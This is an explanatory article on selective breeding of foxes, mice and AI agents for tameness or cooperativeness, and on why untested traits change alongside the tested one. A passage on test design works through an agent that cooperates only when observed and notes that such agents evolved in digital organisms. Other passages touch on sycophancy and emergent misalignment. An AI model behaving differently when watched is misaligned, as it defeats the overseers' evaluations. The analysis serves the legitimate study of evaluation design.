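# Selecting agents for tameness or cooperativeness: which other traits change, and why

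## What it means to select a population for a behaviour

Selecting a population for a behaviour means testing its members for that behaviour, letting those that score best produce the next generation, and repeating. Farmers have long bred animals this way, sometimes without meaning to, and computer scientists apply the same procedure to programs, neural networks and the written instructions given to language models. The average score usually rises. Other traits often change too, including some that nobody tested or wanted to change, and researchers disagree about why.

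In the 1950s the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding farm foxes only for tameness towards people. According to the standard account, repeated in *The domestication of the larynx*, white spots, floppy ears and curly tails appeared within six generations. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes selection among twenty AI agents that answered arithmetic questions. All twenty ran on the same large language model (LLM, a neural network trained to continue text) and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each question. One market charged agents for every token, or word fragment, that they wrote. Altered copies of the most profitable agents replaced those that went bankrupt. After 25 rounds the agents wrote about half as much, and the share of correct answers had fallen from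 37% to 10%, although the market put no price on accuracy.

Both are unselected changes, meaning changes in a trait that nobody used to choose the parents. The agents' collapse in accuracy was a side effect of the selection, because accuracy did not collapse in a neutral control where Pilgrim and colleagues removed and copied agents at random. Whether the change in the foxes was also a side effect is still disputed. Gleeson and Wilson (2023), in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, relay the critics' main point that the founding foxes came from a fur farm and already had some of the traits in question.

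### Variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction

Selection has three requirements, which Pilgrim and colleagues take from a 1970 paper by the biologist Richard Lewontin. Members of the population must differ, offspring must inherit the differences, and some members must leave more offspring than others because of those differences. A population can meet these requirements without human involvement. *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, by the cognitive scientist Harnad (2009), treats the animal breeder as just one kind of environment, in which a person, rather than a predator, culls the unsuitable animals. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) rejects the split between artificial and natural selection, and defines domestication as evolution in response to surroundings that humans have made.

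The split is still useful in practice for marking who controls reproduction. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry separate "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and decide who reproduces, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the environment does the selecting (abstract reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*). Real breeding usually involves both. Belyaev decided which foxes to mate, but the foxes also had to survive and raise young in cages.

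What offspring inherit varies considerably between kinds of population. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, built small language models that reproduce by writing a "genome", computer code that builds a new model and also serves as its training data. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a simpler scheme in which a computer adds random numbers to a network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, and keeps or discards the altered network according to its error.

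| Population | What offspring inherit | Source of variation | What decides who reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm foxes | Genes from two parents | Mutation, and the reshuffling of genes at mating | The experimenter's score for tameness, plus survival and fertility in cages |
| Hintze's self-copying models | The text of the genome | The model's own copying errors | Whether the copied code still builds a working model |
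| Whitelam and colleagues' networks | The weights | Random numbers added to every weight | The altered network's error compared with the old one's |
| Pilgrim and colleagues' agents | The system prompt | A language model's rewriting of the prompt | Profit: bankrupt agents drop out, and the five most profitable supply the parents |

Selection can change only traits that offspring inherit. A fox that learns to trust its keeper does not pass that trust to its pups through its genes. Evolvable AI systems, however, could inherit acquired traits and improve by design rather than by chance mutation, according to a research summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. In the arithmetic market, selection could change only the prompts, because every agent used the same fixed model.

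Evolution also requires variation. Hintze points out that a language model that copies its own weight file cannot evolve, because its copies are perfect. The models that write out a genome do make mistakes. Hintze sampled 20 offspring in each of three generations. In each sample, 14 or 15 were exact copies, and every error in the others broke the code. Hintze then added comments, which are lines that the models copy but the computer never runs. A misspelling in one comment did not break the code, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it. Such errors neither help nor harm, so they spread or disappear through drift, the change that comes from chance differences in which members reproduce. Drift is strongest when few members reproduce. When selection acted on only part of the genome, that part adapted and the rest drifted.

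### Tameness, docility and cooperativeness

Authors do not agree on what a tame animal is. Gleeson and Wilson collect definitions that include reduced fear of humans, an absence of aggressive and defensive reactions, and a weaker response to stress of any kind. Many writers also use "tame" and "docile" as synonyms. These meanings need to be kept separate here, because a breeder who selects for one of these traits may not get the others.

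Tameness is low fear of humans and low aggression towards them; some tests also require the animal to approach willingly. Docility is readiness to be handled or directed without resistance. Cooperativeness is readiness to accept a loss, or give up a gain, to benefit others or the group. These traits can occur separately. A hand-reared goat may walk up to any stranger and still refuse to be led, so it is tame but not docile. A docile sheep may still be afraid of people, hanging limp in the shearer's grip while its heart races. Wolves cooperate closely when they hunt and share the kill, but they run from people.

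Fear of humans has no obvious counterpart in a computer program, so work on AI mostly concerns docility and cooperativeness. These two traits can also occur separately. An agent that obeys every instruction, including an instruction to take more than its share of a common pool, is docile but uncooperative. If it ignores its operator and gives its points to other players, it is cooperative but not docile. Tameness, docility and cooperativeness are all dispositions, meaning lasting tendencies that hold across situations. A test records only acts, which may have temporary causes, as when a fox is calm because it has just eaten.

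### Choosing among agents and training a single one

Most AI developers train one model by gradient descent instead of breeding models. A computer works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the model's error, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Selection needs only a score for each whole agent, and it changes which agents the population contains. The agents in the arithmetic market learned nothing, because they had no feedback or memory and nobody told them how the market paid. Their case therefore differs from reward hacking, in which an agent collects a reward without doing the task its designers intended.

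Mathematically the two are closer than they look. Whitelam and colleagues proved that when mutations are small, repeated mutation and acceptance moves a network's weights x according to

dx/dt = −(βσ²/2) ∇U(x) + random noise

Here U is the error, ∇U its slope, σ the size of the mutations, and β how strictly the procedure rejects worse networks. Without the noise, this is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. The proof covers a single network mutated repeatedly. It does not extend to more complicated schemes, such as those with communicating populations or networks whose structure also mutates.

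Traits that are not selected for can still drift at random. Evolution strategies, a method somewhere between breeding and gradient training, make many randomly altered copies of a model, score each copy, and move the original towards the average of the alterations, weighted by score. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) compared this with GRPO, a standard gradient method that samples several answers from one model and makes the better ones more likely. The two methods reached similar accuracy on four tasks, but after the first task the evolution strategy had moved the weights 87 times as far, mostly as a random walk in directions that made little difference to the score. Hoy and colleagues derive that the squared distance of this walk grows as α²dT/N, where α is the step size, d the number of weights, T the number of steps and N the number of copies. For their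 step size of 0.00075, roughly four billion weights, 100 steps and 30 copies, the formula gives a distance of about 87, and the measured distance was 87.28. Because N is in the denominator, the walk is longer when there are fewer copies, just as unselected traits drift furthest in small herds.

Researchers disagree about whether large weight drift harms a model's other abilities. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on number puzzles and tested it on an older skill, choosing sensible endings for sentences. Its score on that skill fell about 10% from its best level under the evolution strategy but held steady under GRPO, and they attribute the loss to the size of the drift. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that a sparse set of the larger weight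 changes produced the gains on the trained task, that most of the remaining movement contributed little, and that under suitable settings the model kept most of its other abilities. They attribute the earlier losses to overfitting, and Abdi and colleagues did train on only 200 examples per task. Hoy and colleagues also trained on 200 examples per task, and their results were mixed. General knowledge fell 3.7 points under the evolution strategy and rose 0.8 under GRPO, whereas instruction-following rose 2.2 points under the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 under GRPO, so both methods shifted abilities that neither was training. Large drift therefore looks like a risk to other abilities, but not a reliable sign that they have been lost.

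Gradient training can also change an untargeted trait in ways that a random walk doesn't explain. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) gave five finished models further training (fine-tuning) on warmly worded replies, and wrong answers rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. The same training with coldly worded replies caused no consistent loss of accuracy. Models fine-tuned on something narrow, such as insecure code, also begin to misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces this to a small set of internal directions shared by several kinds of bad training data. The model had these directions before fine-tuning, and blocking them during training cut broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero. This is strong evidence for a shared internal cause,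 but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), published four months later, still treats the breadth of the effect as an open question.

Some developers combine the two approaches in population-based training, which trains many agents at once and replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones.

### From "correlated variation" to "domestication syndrome"

Darwin noticed that certain traits of domestic animals vary together and called this "correlated variation". He also described "unconscious selection", the heritable effect of human actions that nobody intended as breeding. The word "syndrome" came later, from botany. Gleeson and Wilson trace it to Harlan and colleagues, who in 1973 described an "adaptation syndrome" in cereals and attributed it to people sowing seed from the last harvest. In 1984 Hammer wrote of a "domestication syndrome" in crops and suggested that the term might suit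 animals too. The term became common for animals after 2014, when Wilkins and colleagues proposed that tameness, patchy coats and short jaws all originate in the neural crest, a group of cells in the early embryo that gives rise to many tissues. The syndrome has never been a fixed list. *The taming of the neural crest* finds that most domesticated mammals show only a subset of the traits, and the full set appears in dogs. Lord and colleagues object on logical grounds to using the syndrome as a test of domestication, because one must already know which populations are domestic to establish which traits belong to it.

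### What could explain an unselected change

One possible reason an unselected trait changes is that it shares an inherited cause with the selected trait. Biologists call it pleiotropy when one inherited factor affects several traits, and linkage when separate factors are inherited together because they sit close to each other. A system prompt can produce pleiotropy if it tells the model to answer without showing any working, which saves tokens but also removes the steps by which the model gets a long multiplication right. It can produce linkage if it asks for short answers and, two lines later, for answers in French, because selection for brevity might then also spread the French. An unselected change that selection causes in this way is called a correlated response. Observation alone cannot identify it. In Harnad's example, a fox with a smooth tail also runs fast, and someone has to alter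 one trait and leave the other to learn which helps it survive.

Conditions in captivity may also select for traits that the breeder never scored. Early fox farmers found that most foxes would not breed in captivity and that females often ate their young. Calmer females seem to have left more offspring, so fur farming was probably selecting for calm long before Belyaev was. This history fits the skull comparisons in *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, where wild foxes differ more from farmed foxes than unselected farm foxes differ from tame ones, though the samples were small. Gleeson and Wilson argue that such pressures would produce similar traits in many species without any shared genetic mechanism. In captivity, males no longer fight for mates, females have fewer males to choose from, food is plentiful, predators are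 absent, and mothers live under unusual stress. Their best evidence is an old experiment in which King and Donaldson bred wild-caught rats for 25 generations without trying to tame them. The rats still lost their fear of people, and piebald and albino coats appeared.

Conditions such as handling and diet can change an animal within its lifetime without any inherited difference. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a scientific opinion on animals kept for fur, excludes such effects from domestication because every captive animal shares them. The equivalent for software agents is a change in the task. If one group got harder sums, its accuracy would fall without any selection, so Pilgrim and colleagues gave every market the same 25 questions.

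Chance can also change a population, first through a few unrepresentative founders whose effect can be permanent (the founder effect), and then through drift in later generations. Chance is hard to separate from selection by captivity because the same event can involve both. Only six of King and Donaldson's 20 wild females bred, so the line began with few mothers, all of them able to breed in captivity. In populations of prompts or programs, the process that produces variants may also be biased. If a language model that rewrites prompts tends to make them more elaborate, the prompts will become more elaborate over time even if parents are chosen at random.

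Comparing a tame line with its wild relatives cannot show which of these explanations is right, because the two differ in founders, surroundings and selection. Wild relatives are also poor stand-ins for the ancestor because, as Lord and colleagues point out, they have been evolving since the split for just as long as the domestic population has. A neutral control from the same founders, kept in the same cages, removes most of these differences. The remaining differences come from the breeder's selection or from chance, and distinguishing them requires replicate lines.

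## Choosing the test that decides which agents reproduce

A test records only behavior, so any inherited trait that raises the score will tend to spread, whether or not the breeder meant to select for it. If the test is whether a mouse stays put when a hand comes near, a fearless mouse passes, but so does one that is frozen with fright or one that sees and hears too poorly to notice the hand. Poor senses are a real possibility. Gleeson and Wilson cite Hemmer's view that domestic animals perceive their surroundings less well in general, and that poorer hearing and eyesight may spare them some stress.

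### Tolerating a hand and approaching it

*Selection for reluctance to avoid humans during the domestication of mice* (Goto, Tanave and colleagues, 2013) divides tameness into passive tameness, which is reluctance to avoid humans, and active tameness, which is motivation to approach them. The researchers tested 12 males from each of 17 inbred strains, ten from wild mice and seven from laboratory or pet mice. In the active test, an experimenter held a gloved hand about 10 cm from the mouse for a minute, moving the fingers slightly, and timed how long the mouse faced or touched it. In the passive test, the experimenter slowly followed the mouse with the hand and timed how long the mouse accepted being touched. A third test measured how long the mouse stayed on a hand while a thumb stroked its back.

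The domesticated mouse strains accepted touch and stayed on the hand longer than the wild strains did. In the active test, the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they faced or touched the hand. Goto and colleagues conclude that the people who domesticated mice selected for passive tameness and probably never for active tameness.

Some strains scored well on only one component. CAST, a wild strain from Thailand, was one of the two strains that touched the hand longest, but it did not accept touch for especially long. An earlier study had ranked CAST among the four wildest of 21 strains. JF1, which descends from Japanese pet mice, accepted touch readily but seldom touched the hand. A breeder using the active test would therefore have kept CAST and discarded JF1, while one using the passive test would have done the opposite. Freezing probably does not explain the high passive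 scores, because the strains that accepted touch longest also tended to move around more.

The active test is also the noisier of the two. Strains' average scores at six and eight weeks of age had a correlation of 0.85 for accepting touch, but only 0.52 for touching the hand. Inherited differences between strains accounted for 60–66% of the variation in accepting touch and 15–38% in touching the hand.

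### Mice bred to approach

Matsumoto, Goto and colleagues (2017) then selected for active tameness in *Selective breeding and selection mapping using a novel wild-derived heterogeneous stock*. They crossed eight wild strains to make a varied stock and divided it into a selected line, S1, and a neutral control, C1, each with 16 breeding pairs. Two generations later, they split a second selected line, S2, from C1, and a second control, C2, from S1. They tested up to five males and five females from each family in the selected lines and bred from the male and the female that touched the hand longest. They chose breeders at random in the controls.

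By the twelfth generation, S1 mice touched the hand for an average of 3.4 seconds of the minute and S2 mice for 7.2 seconds, compared with 1.1 and 1.0 seconds in the controls. Progress was slow, with a realised heritability (the share of the chosen parents' advantage that reappears in their offspring) of about 7% in S1 and 20% in S2.

Part of the gap opened because touching declined in the controls. In *Combined change of behavioral traits for domestication and gene‐networks in mice*, Matsumoto, Nagayama and colleagues (2021) followed the lines to generation 16. By then touching had fallen clearly in both controls, while S1 showed no significant trend after correction for testing nine traits. Looking at S1 alone, one might conclude that selection had failed, but the controls suggest that it countered a decline. Nobody knows what caused the decline. Drift is unlikely because both controls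 fell in a similar way. Three experimenters took turns over the generations, but a change of experimenter should affect all four groups alike.

Selecting for approach raised passive tameness too. In S1, the time mice spent accepting touch rose far more clearly than the time they spent touching the hand. *Increased abundance of Limosilactobacillus reuteri in the gut* (Biswa, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports that at generation 27 both selected lines scored higher than their controls on touching, accepting touch and staying on the hand. This fits the active test, since a mouse that bolts at the first contact cannot build up a long contact time. A mouse can do well on the passive test without approaching the hand, which may be why laboratory mice tolerate people without seeking them out.

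*Association of tameness and sociability but no sign of domestication syndrome* (Venkatachalam, Biswa and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tame mice preferred social stimuli more strongly and spent longer in non-aggressive behaviour. Exploration, anxiety, ultrasonic calls and the physical traits of the domestication syndrome did not change. A conference poster, *Neural mechanism underlying motivation to approach humans in mice showing active tameness* (2026), adds that the tame mice were still as aggressive in defending territory, although three brain regions that normally respond to threats were less active. The finding on calls may depend on the situation, since *Selective breeding makes mice playful towards humans and other mice* (National Institute of Genetics, 2026) reports that tame mice call ultrasonically when tickled, chase the hand, and play with each other, while ordinary mice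 respond little.

The two selected lines seem to have reached their higher scores through partly different genetic changes. In S2, a stretch of chromosome 11 from one founder strain became much more common than expected from drift. S1 had lost that version early on, apparently by chance, but still responded to selection. In the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and stress, 184 genes differed in activity between S2 and C1 and 494 between S1 and C2, but only seven changed in the same direction in both comparisons.

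A mouse can also score higher without any genetic change. Biswa and colleagues found more of the gut bacterium *Limosilactobacillus reuteri* in both selected lines and gave one strain of it to control mice for three weeks. The treated mice touched the hand for longer than untreated ones, but did not accept touch or stay on the hand for markedly longer. Biswa and colleagues attribute the bacterial difference between the lines to selection, but the groups lived on separate racks, so a bacterium might also have spread within a line for reasons unrelated to breeding.

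### Reactive and proactive aggression

Tameness also includes low aggression towards people, and many researchers divide aggression into two kinds. Reactive aggression is an impulsive response to a threat or provocation, such as a cornered fox's bite. Proactive aggression is planned to gain a reward. Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, equates docility with a low tendency towards reactive aggression and argues that domestication selects against such aggression. Šimić, Vukić and colleagues (2020), in *Molecules, Mechanisms, and Disorders of Self-Domestication*, similarly define tameness as weaker fear and weaker fear-driven aggression.

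If they are right, selecting for tameness could leave proactive aggression intact. An approaching hand provokes reactive aggression, so the tester can reject animals that show it. An animal has nothing to gain from a planned attack on the hand, so the test doesn't measure proactive aggression. Experimenters who bred mice for slow attack timed how long each mouse took to attack an intruder, which also measures a response to provocation.

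Wrangham's main case is our own species, which he thinks has undergone "self-domestication" over the past 300,000 years. People fight within their groups 100 to 1,000 times less often than chimpanzees do, but mobile hunter-gatherers die in conflicts between groups at rates of the same order as chimpanzees. He proposes that language allowed weaker men to plot together and execute domineering ones, which removed hot-tempered fighters from the population. These executions were themselves proactive aggression, so on this account nothing selected against it. *Honor in the Wild* cites Wrangham for the stronger claim that proactive aggression increased as people gained self-control, but in the 2019 paper he calls the relationship between docility and proactive aggression unknown.

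One objection is that the two kinds of aggression are hard to tell apart. *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders* notes that one person can show both, which has led Bushman and Anderson, among others, to dispute a strict division. *Maladaptive Aggression* says the two partly overlap. For example, someone who spends a week planning revenge for an insult shows features of both. *Cold-Blooded and on Purpose*, a review of the biology, accepts that the behaviours overlap but cites evidence that their hormonal, genetic and brain mechanisms are related yet separate. The mechanisms matter more to a breeder than the labels, because selection could lower one kind more than the other even if their inherited causes were only partly separate.

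Wrangham's evidence that such selection occurred in humans is weaker. He treats short faces and small teeth as signs of selection against reactive aggression, partly because Belyaev's foxes and mink developed similar features. Critics dispute the fox evidence, and the mice bred for active tameness show none of the expected physical traits. But those mice test his theory only indirectly, because Matsumoto and colleagues selected them for approach and never scored aggression. *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* argues that self-domestication theory, which scholars long dismissed as vague and untestable, has since overcome many of these problems. Wrangham concedes that his own explanation is hard to test and that the date at which language became good enough for plotting is speculative.

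Aggression may also change form. *From Physical Aggression to Verbal Behavior* proposes that verbal aggression partly replaced reactive physical aggression in human evolution. If so, a test that counts only physical attacks would overstate the fall in aggression.

### Four scores for cooperativeness

The simplest score for cooperativeness is the amount an agent gives away, but it is hard to interpret. Giving five points out of a hundred is a smaller sacrifice than giving five out of ten, and an agent may give only because it expects something back.

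Psychologists correct for the price of giving by measuring social value orientation, the weight that someone places on other people's payoffs. The tester offers a series of choices and looks for the weight w that best explains them, assuming that the agent maximises

own payoff + w × other's payoff

An agent that gives up 2 points so that another gains 6 must have a w of at least 1/3. If it refuses to give up 2 points so that another gains 3, its w is at most 2/3. A selfish agent has a w of zero, and an agent that gives up points to harm others has a negative w. The method works only if the choices reflect what the agent values, because an agent that expects the tester to reward generosity will appear to have a higher w than it has.

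Group payoff, the total its members earn, shows whether cooperation achieves anything. But it is a poor measure of individual cooperation, because a free-rider in a generous group shares in a high total. Some breeders select whole groups instead, which changes the traits that selection favours.

The fourth score measures how much an agent's cooperation depends on its partner. One version is the agent's rate of cooperation after its partner has cooperated, minus its rate after its partner has defected. An agent that always copies its partner's last move scores 1. Agents that always cooperate and agents that always defect both score 0, so this score is useful only alongside the overall rate of cooperation.

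### Three agents with the same score

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. For example, each might get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In any single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

In the test, each of three agents plays ten observed rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The first agent cooperates unconditionally. The second is a reciprocator, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. The third cooperates only when observed. The table gives each agent's points over ten rounds, followed by its partner's.

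| Agent | Observed, partner cooperates | Unobserved, partner cooperates | Unobserved, partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 30 / 30 | 30 / 30 | 0 / 50 |
| Reciprocator | 30 / 30 | 30 / 30 | 9 / 14 |
| Cooperates only when observed | 30 / 30 | 50 / 0 | 10 / 10 |

In the test, none of the four scores distinguishes the agents. Each agent gives up 2 points a round so that its partner gains 3, which implies a w of at least 2/3. Each pair earns 60 points in total. The tester cannot calculate the fourth score, because the partner never defects.

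Adding an observed partner that defects would expose the reciprocator, which stops cooperating after one round. The third agent cooperates whenever it is observed, so only rounds that it believes are unobserved can expose it. Group payoff can also mislead when partners defect. The totals in the last column are 50, 23 and 20, so the agent that lets its partner exploit it ranks first.

If only the test score decides who reproduces, the three types have equal chances and their shares change by drift. If points earned outside the test also count, agents that cooperate only when observed have an edge. In a large population with equal numbers of each type, paired at random for ten unobserved rounds, these agents would earn an average of about 24.7 points, compared with 23 for reciprocators and 20 for unconditional cooperators. Agents of this kind can evolve without anyone designing them. *The Surprising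 Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes self-copying computer programs, called digital organisms, that evolved to behave differently in a test environment.

### Asking language models about themselves

Giving a language model a personality questionnaire takes much less work than observing it across many situations. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) checked whether the answers predict behaviour. They gave 12 models two standard questionnaires, one on the Big Five personality traits, which include agreeableness, and one on self-control. The models then did tasks adapted from psychology, including a card game that measures risk-taking. Another task measured sycophancy. The model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's contrary opinion attached and could keep or change its answer.

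Only about 24% of the links between a reported trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction expected from studies of humans, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Han and colleagues also instructed models to adopt an agreeable persona. The models then described themselves as much more agreeable, but their sycophancy barely changed (an estimated effect of 0.03, indistinguishable from zero).

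A model's answers may still carry information. A reported trait could predict behaviour in a way peculiar to models, and the comparison with humans would count that as a failure. Larger models also did better. The best, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, matched the human direction 82% of the time and was the only one clearly above chance. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may differ. Even so, a developer who selected models like these by questionnaire would mainly be selecting for how they describe themselves. Training can also change those descriptions. Models rated themselves as more agreeable and less neurotic after instruction training than before it.

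### What each test would let through

The table lists agents that would do well on each test although they lack the disposition the breeder wants.

| Test | Agents that would also pass |
|---|---|
| Not fleeing from a hand | Frightened animals that freeze; animals with dull senses; animals that tolerate people but never seek them out |
| Approaching a hand | Bold or curious animals that resist handling; animals that still attack their own kind |
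| Not attacking when provoked | Animals or people that attack by plan, for gain |
| Amount given | Agents that give in order to get something back; agents that give to anyone, including exploiters |
| Weight on others' payoffs | Agents that choose generously because they expect the tester to reward it |
| Group payoff | Free-riders with generous partners; cooperators that let others exploit them |
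| Cooperation that depends on the partner's | Reciprocators that would exploit a partner unable to retaliate |
| Self-description | Models that describe themselves as agreeable and behave otherwise |

The fox experimenters in Russia put a hand into the cage and scored avoidance, aggression and approach together. Requiring a good score on each of two separate tests is stricter. Of the 17 mouse strains, CAST would fail the passive test and JF1 the active one, while a laboratory strain called 129 would pass both. But if a fifth of the animals pass each test and the two scores are unrelated, only 4 in 100 pass both. With so few parents, drift becomes a strong cause of change in every other trait.

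## Predicting which other traits will change

Once a breeder has chosen a test, they can use quantitative genetics (the study of traits that many genes influence) to predict how much the tested trait will change and how much other traits will change with it. The prediction depends on how strictly the breeder selects, and on how much of each trait, and of the association between traits, is inherited.

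### The selected trait

Suppose a breeder scores animals for docility and keeps the top 20%. The chosen parents' average exceeds the population's by an amount S, the selection differential. Their offspring usually exceed the old average by less, because some of the parents' advantage came from luck, mood or rearing. If R is the gain in the offspring's average, then

R = h²S

The breeder's equation predicts that if parents average S above the population mean, their offspring will average h²S above it. The heritability h² is V_A/V_P, where V_P is the variance of the observed scores and V_A is the part of that variance due to inherited effects that add up. Walsh (2023), in *Short-Term Selection Response*, derives the equation from the fact that h² is the slope of the straight line that best predicts an offspring's score from the average of its parents' scores.

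S depends on both how much the animals vary and how choosy the breeder is. Breeders separate the two by writing S = iσ_P, where σ_P is the phenotypic standard deviation (the spread of the observed scores) and i is the selection intensity. If scores follow a bell curve, i is 0.80 when the breeder keeps the top half, 1.40 for the top 20%, 2.06 for the top 5% and 2.67 for the top 1%. Keeping the top 1% instead of the top 20% therefore leaves a twentieth as many parents but less than doubles the response.

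If docility has a standard deviation of 10 points and a heritability of 0.36, keeping the top 20% gives a selection differential of S = 1.4 × 10 = 14 points and a response of R = 0.36 × 14 = 5.04 points a generation.

### A trait that nobody selected

An animal's breeding value for a trait is the sum of the additive effects of its genes on that trait. Selection for docility raises the average breeding value for docility. If animals with high breeding values for docility tend to have low ones for exploration, this selection will also reduce exploration. The genetic correlation, r(G), is the correlation between breeding values for two traits.

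Call docility X and exploration Y, and let exploration have a standard deviation of 10 and a heritability of 0.25. Breeding values have a standard deviation of hσ_P, which is 0.6 × 10 = 6 for docility and 0.5 × 10 = 5 for exploration. With a genetic correlation of −0.5, each extra point of breeding value for docility comes with −0.5 × 5/6, or about −0.42, points for exploration. Docility rises by 5.04, so exploration falls by 2.1. In *Selection on Multiple Traits* (Walsh, 2023), the same steps lead to a general formula for the correlated response, CR:

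CR(Y) = i × h(X) × h(Y) × r(G) × σP(Y)

Here h(X) and h(Y) are the square roots of the two heritabilities, and σP(Y) is the phenotypic standard deviation of the unselected trait. The example gives 1.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 × (−0.5) × 10 = −2.1.

The correlation observed in the animals is a poor substitute for r(G), because it also includes environmental effects. Say the observed correlation between docility and exploration is −0.2. The chosen parents will then explore 2.8 points less than average. Multiplying 2.8 by the heritability of exploration gives a predicted fall of 0.7, which is a third of the right answer. The two correlations can even differ in sign. *Genetic analysis of digital image derived morphometric traits of black tiger shrimp* reports an observed correlation of +0.05 between body weight and condition factor (weight relative to length), but a genetic correlation of −0.63. Selection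 for weight should therefore reduce condition factor, although the observed correlation would lead a breeder to expect almost no change.

An unselected trait can also change more than the selected one. If X is the selected trait and Y the unselected one, the change in Y divided by the change in X, each measured in standard deviations, is r(G) × h(Y)/h(X). This ratio exceeds 1 if Y is much more heritable than X and the genetic correlation between them is high. Such a difference in heritability may explain why, in one line of mice bred for touching a hand, acceptance of touch rose more clearly than touching did. Among the 17 inbred strains, inherited differences explained over twice as much of the variation in accepting touch as in touching. If the same held in the selected line, a genetic correlation above about 0.65 would be enough for acceptance to change more than touching.

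### Several traits at once

With more than two traits, breeders collect the variances and covariances of the breeding values in a table called the G matrix. Rogers (2023), in *Response to Natural Selection on a Quantitative Character*, sets out the steps that lead to it, which come from papers by Lande in 1979 and by Lande and Arnold in 1983. For one trait, R = (V_A/V_P)S, which is the same as V_A × β if β stands for S/V_P. This β, the selection gradient, is the slope of a line relating an animal's number of offspring, relative to the average, to its score. For several traits the equation becomes

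change = Gβ

where β is now a list with one gradient for each trait. In the example the variances of the breeding values are 6² = 36 and 5² = 25, and their covariance is −0.5 × 6 × 5 = −15. Therefore G = [[36, −15], [−15, 25]]. The gradient for docility is 14/100 = 0.14. The gradient for exploration is zero, even though the chosen parents explore less than average, because the breeder never looked at exploration. Multiplying out gives the same answers as before:

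- docility: 36 × 0.14 + (−15) × 0 = 5.04
- exploration: (−15) × 0.14 + 25 × 0 = −2.1

When several traits are under selection at once, the matrix equation can give very different answers from the breeder's equation applied to each trait separately. In one of Walsh's examples, the selected parents differ from the population by −10 units of oil, +10 of protein and +100 of yield. The breeder's equation predicts responses of −4.5, +2.7 and +35.3, while the matrix equation predicts −13.6, +12.3 and +65.1. The matrix equation also shows that selection was acting against protein, which rose only because of its correlations with the other traits.

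G also shows which changes selection cannot produce. If the genetic correlation in the docility example were −1, exploration would always fall 5 points for every 6 that docility gained, and no choice of parents could raise both. With a correlation of −0.5, selecting on a weighted score of both traits (a selection index) can still hold exploration steady, though docility then rises less than it would if selected alone.

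### Five generations

Five generations of selection would raise docility by 25.2 points and lower exploration by 10.5 if every quantity stayed constant. But the chosen parents are more alike than the population as a whole, so their offspring have a narrower spread of breeding values, which leaves less variation for the next round of selection. Walsh's notes give the Bulmer equation, which predicts this loss for a trait influenced by very many genes of small effect. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying it to the example.

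| Generation | Docility, constant values | Exploration, constant values | Docility, shrinking variance | Exploration, shrinking variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5.0 | −2.1 | +5.0 | −2.1 |
| 2 | +10.1 | −4.2 | +9.5 | −4.0 |
| 3 | +15.1 | −6.3 | +13.8 | −5.7 |
| 4 | +20.2 | −8.4 | +18.0 | −7.5 |
| 5 | +25.2 | −10.5 | +22.2 | −9.2 |

The simple forecast is about 14% too high by generation five. The amount of exploration lost per point of docility gained stays the same, because the variance and the covariance shrink in proportion. If a few genes have large effects, selection can use up the variation in them, and a forecast based on the starting values then becomes inaccurate much sooner.

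### How pleiotropy and linkage tie traits together

A gene can affect several traits (pleiotropy) because its product acts on several targets or because its product belongs to a chain of reactions with several results (Chebib and Guillaume, 2021, *Pleiotropy or linkage?*). For example, a gene variant that reduces a stress hormone might make an animal both easier to handle and less inclined to explore. Each animal that inherits the variant gets both effects, so the breeding values for the two traits are correlated.

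Linkage involves two separate genes. Suppose one affects docility, its neighbour on the chromosome affects exploration, and the docile variant of the first usually sits beside the timid variant of the second. Animals then tend to inherit the two variants together. But when a parent makes eggs or sperm, its paired chromosomes exchange segments, a process called recombination. An exchange between the two genes can put the docile variant next to a bold one. Recombination can't separate the effects of a pleiotropic gene in this way, because both effects come from the same stretch of DNA.

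How strongly two linked genes tie their traits together depends on the recombination fraction c, the share of eggs or sperm in which the two genes have been separated. *A statistical framework for QTL hotspot detection* gives the genetic correlation for two traits, each controlled by one gene, in a backcross (hybrids mated back to one parent strain). The correlation is ±(1 − 2c), so its size is 0.8 when c is 0.1 and zero when c is 0.5, as for genes on different chromosomes. Under random mating, an association between two genes loses a fraction c of its strength each generation. It halves in one generation if the genes are on different chromosomes, and in about 69 generations if they are close neighbours with c = 0.01.

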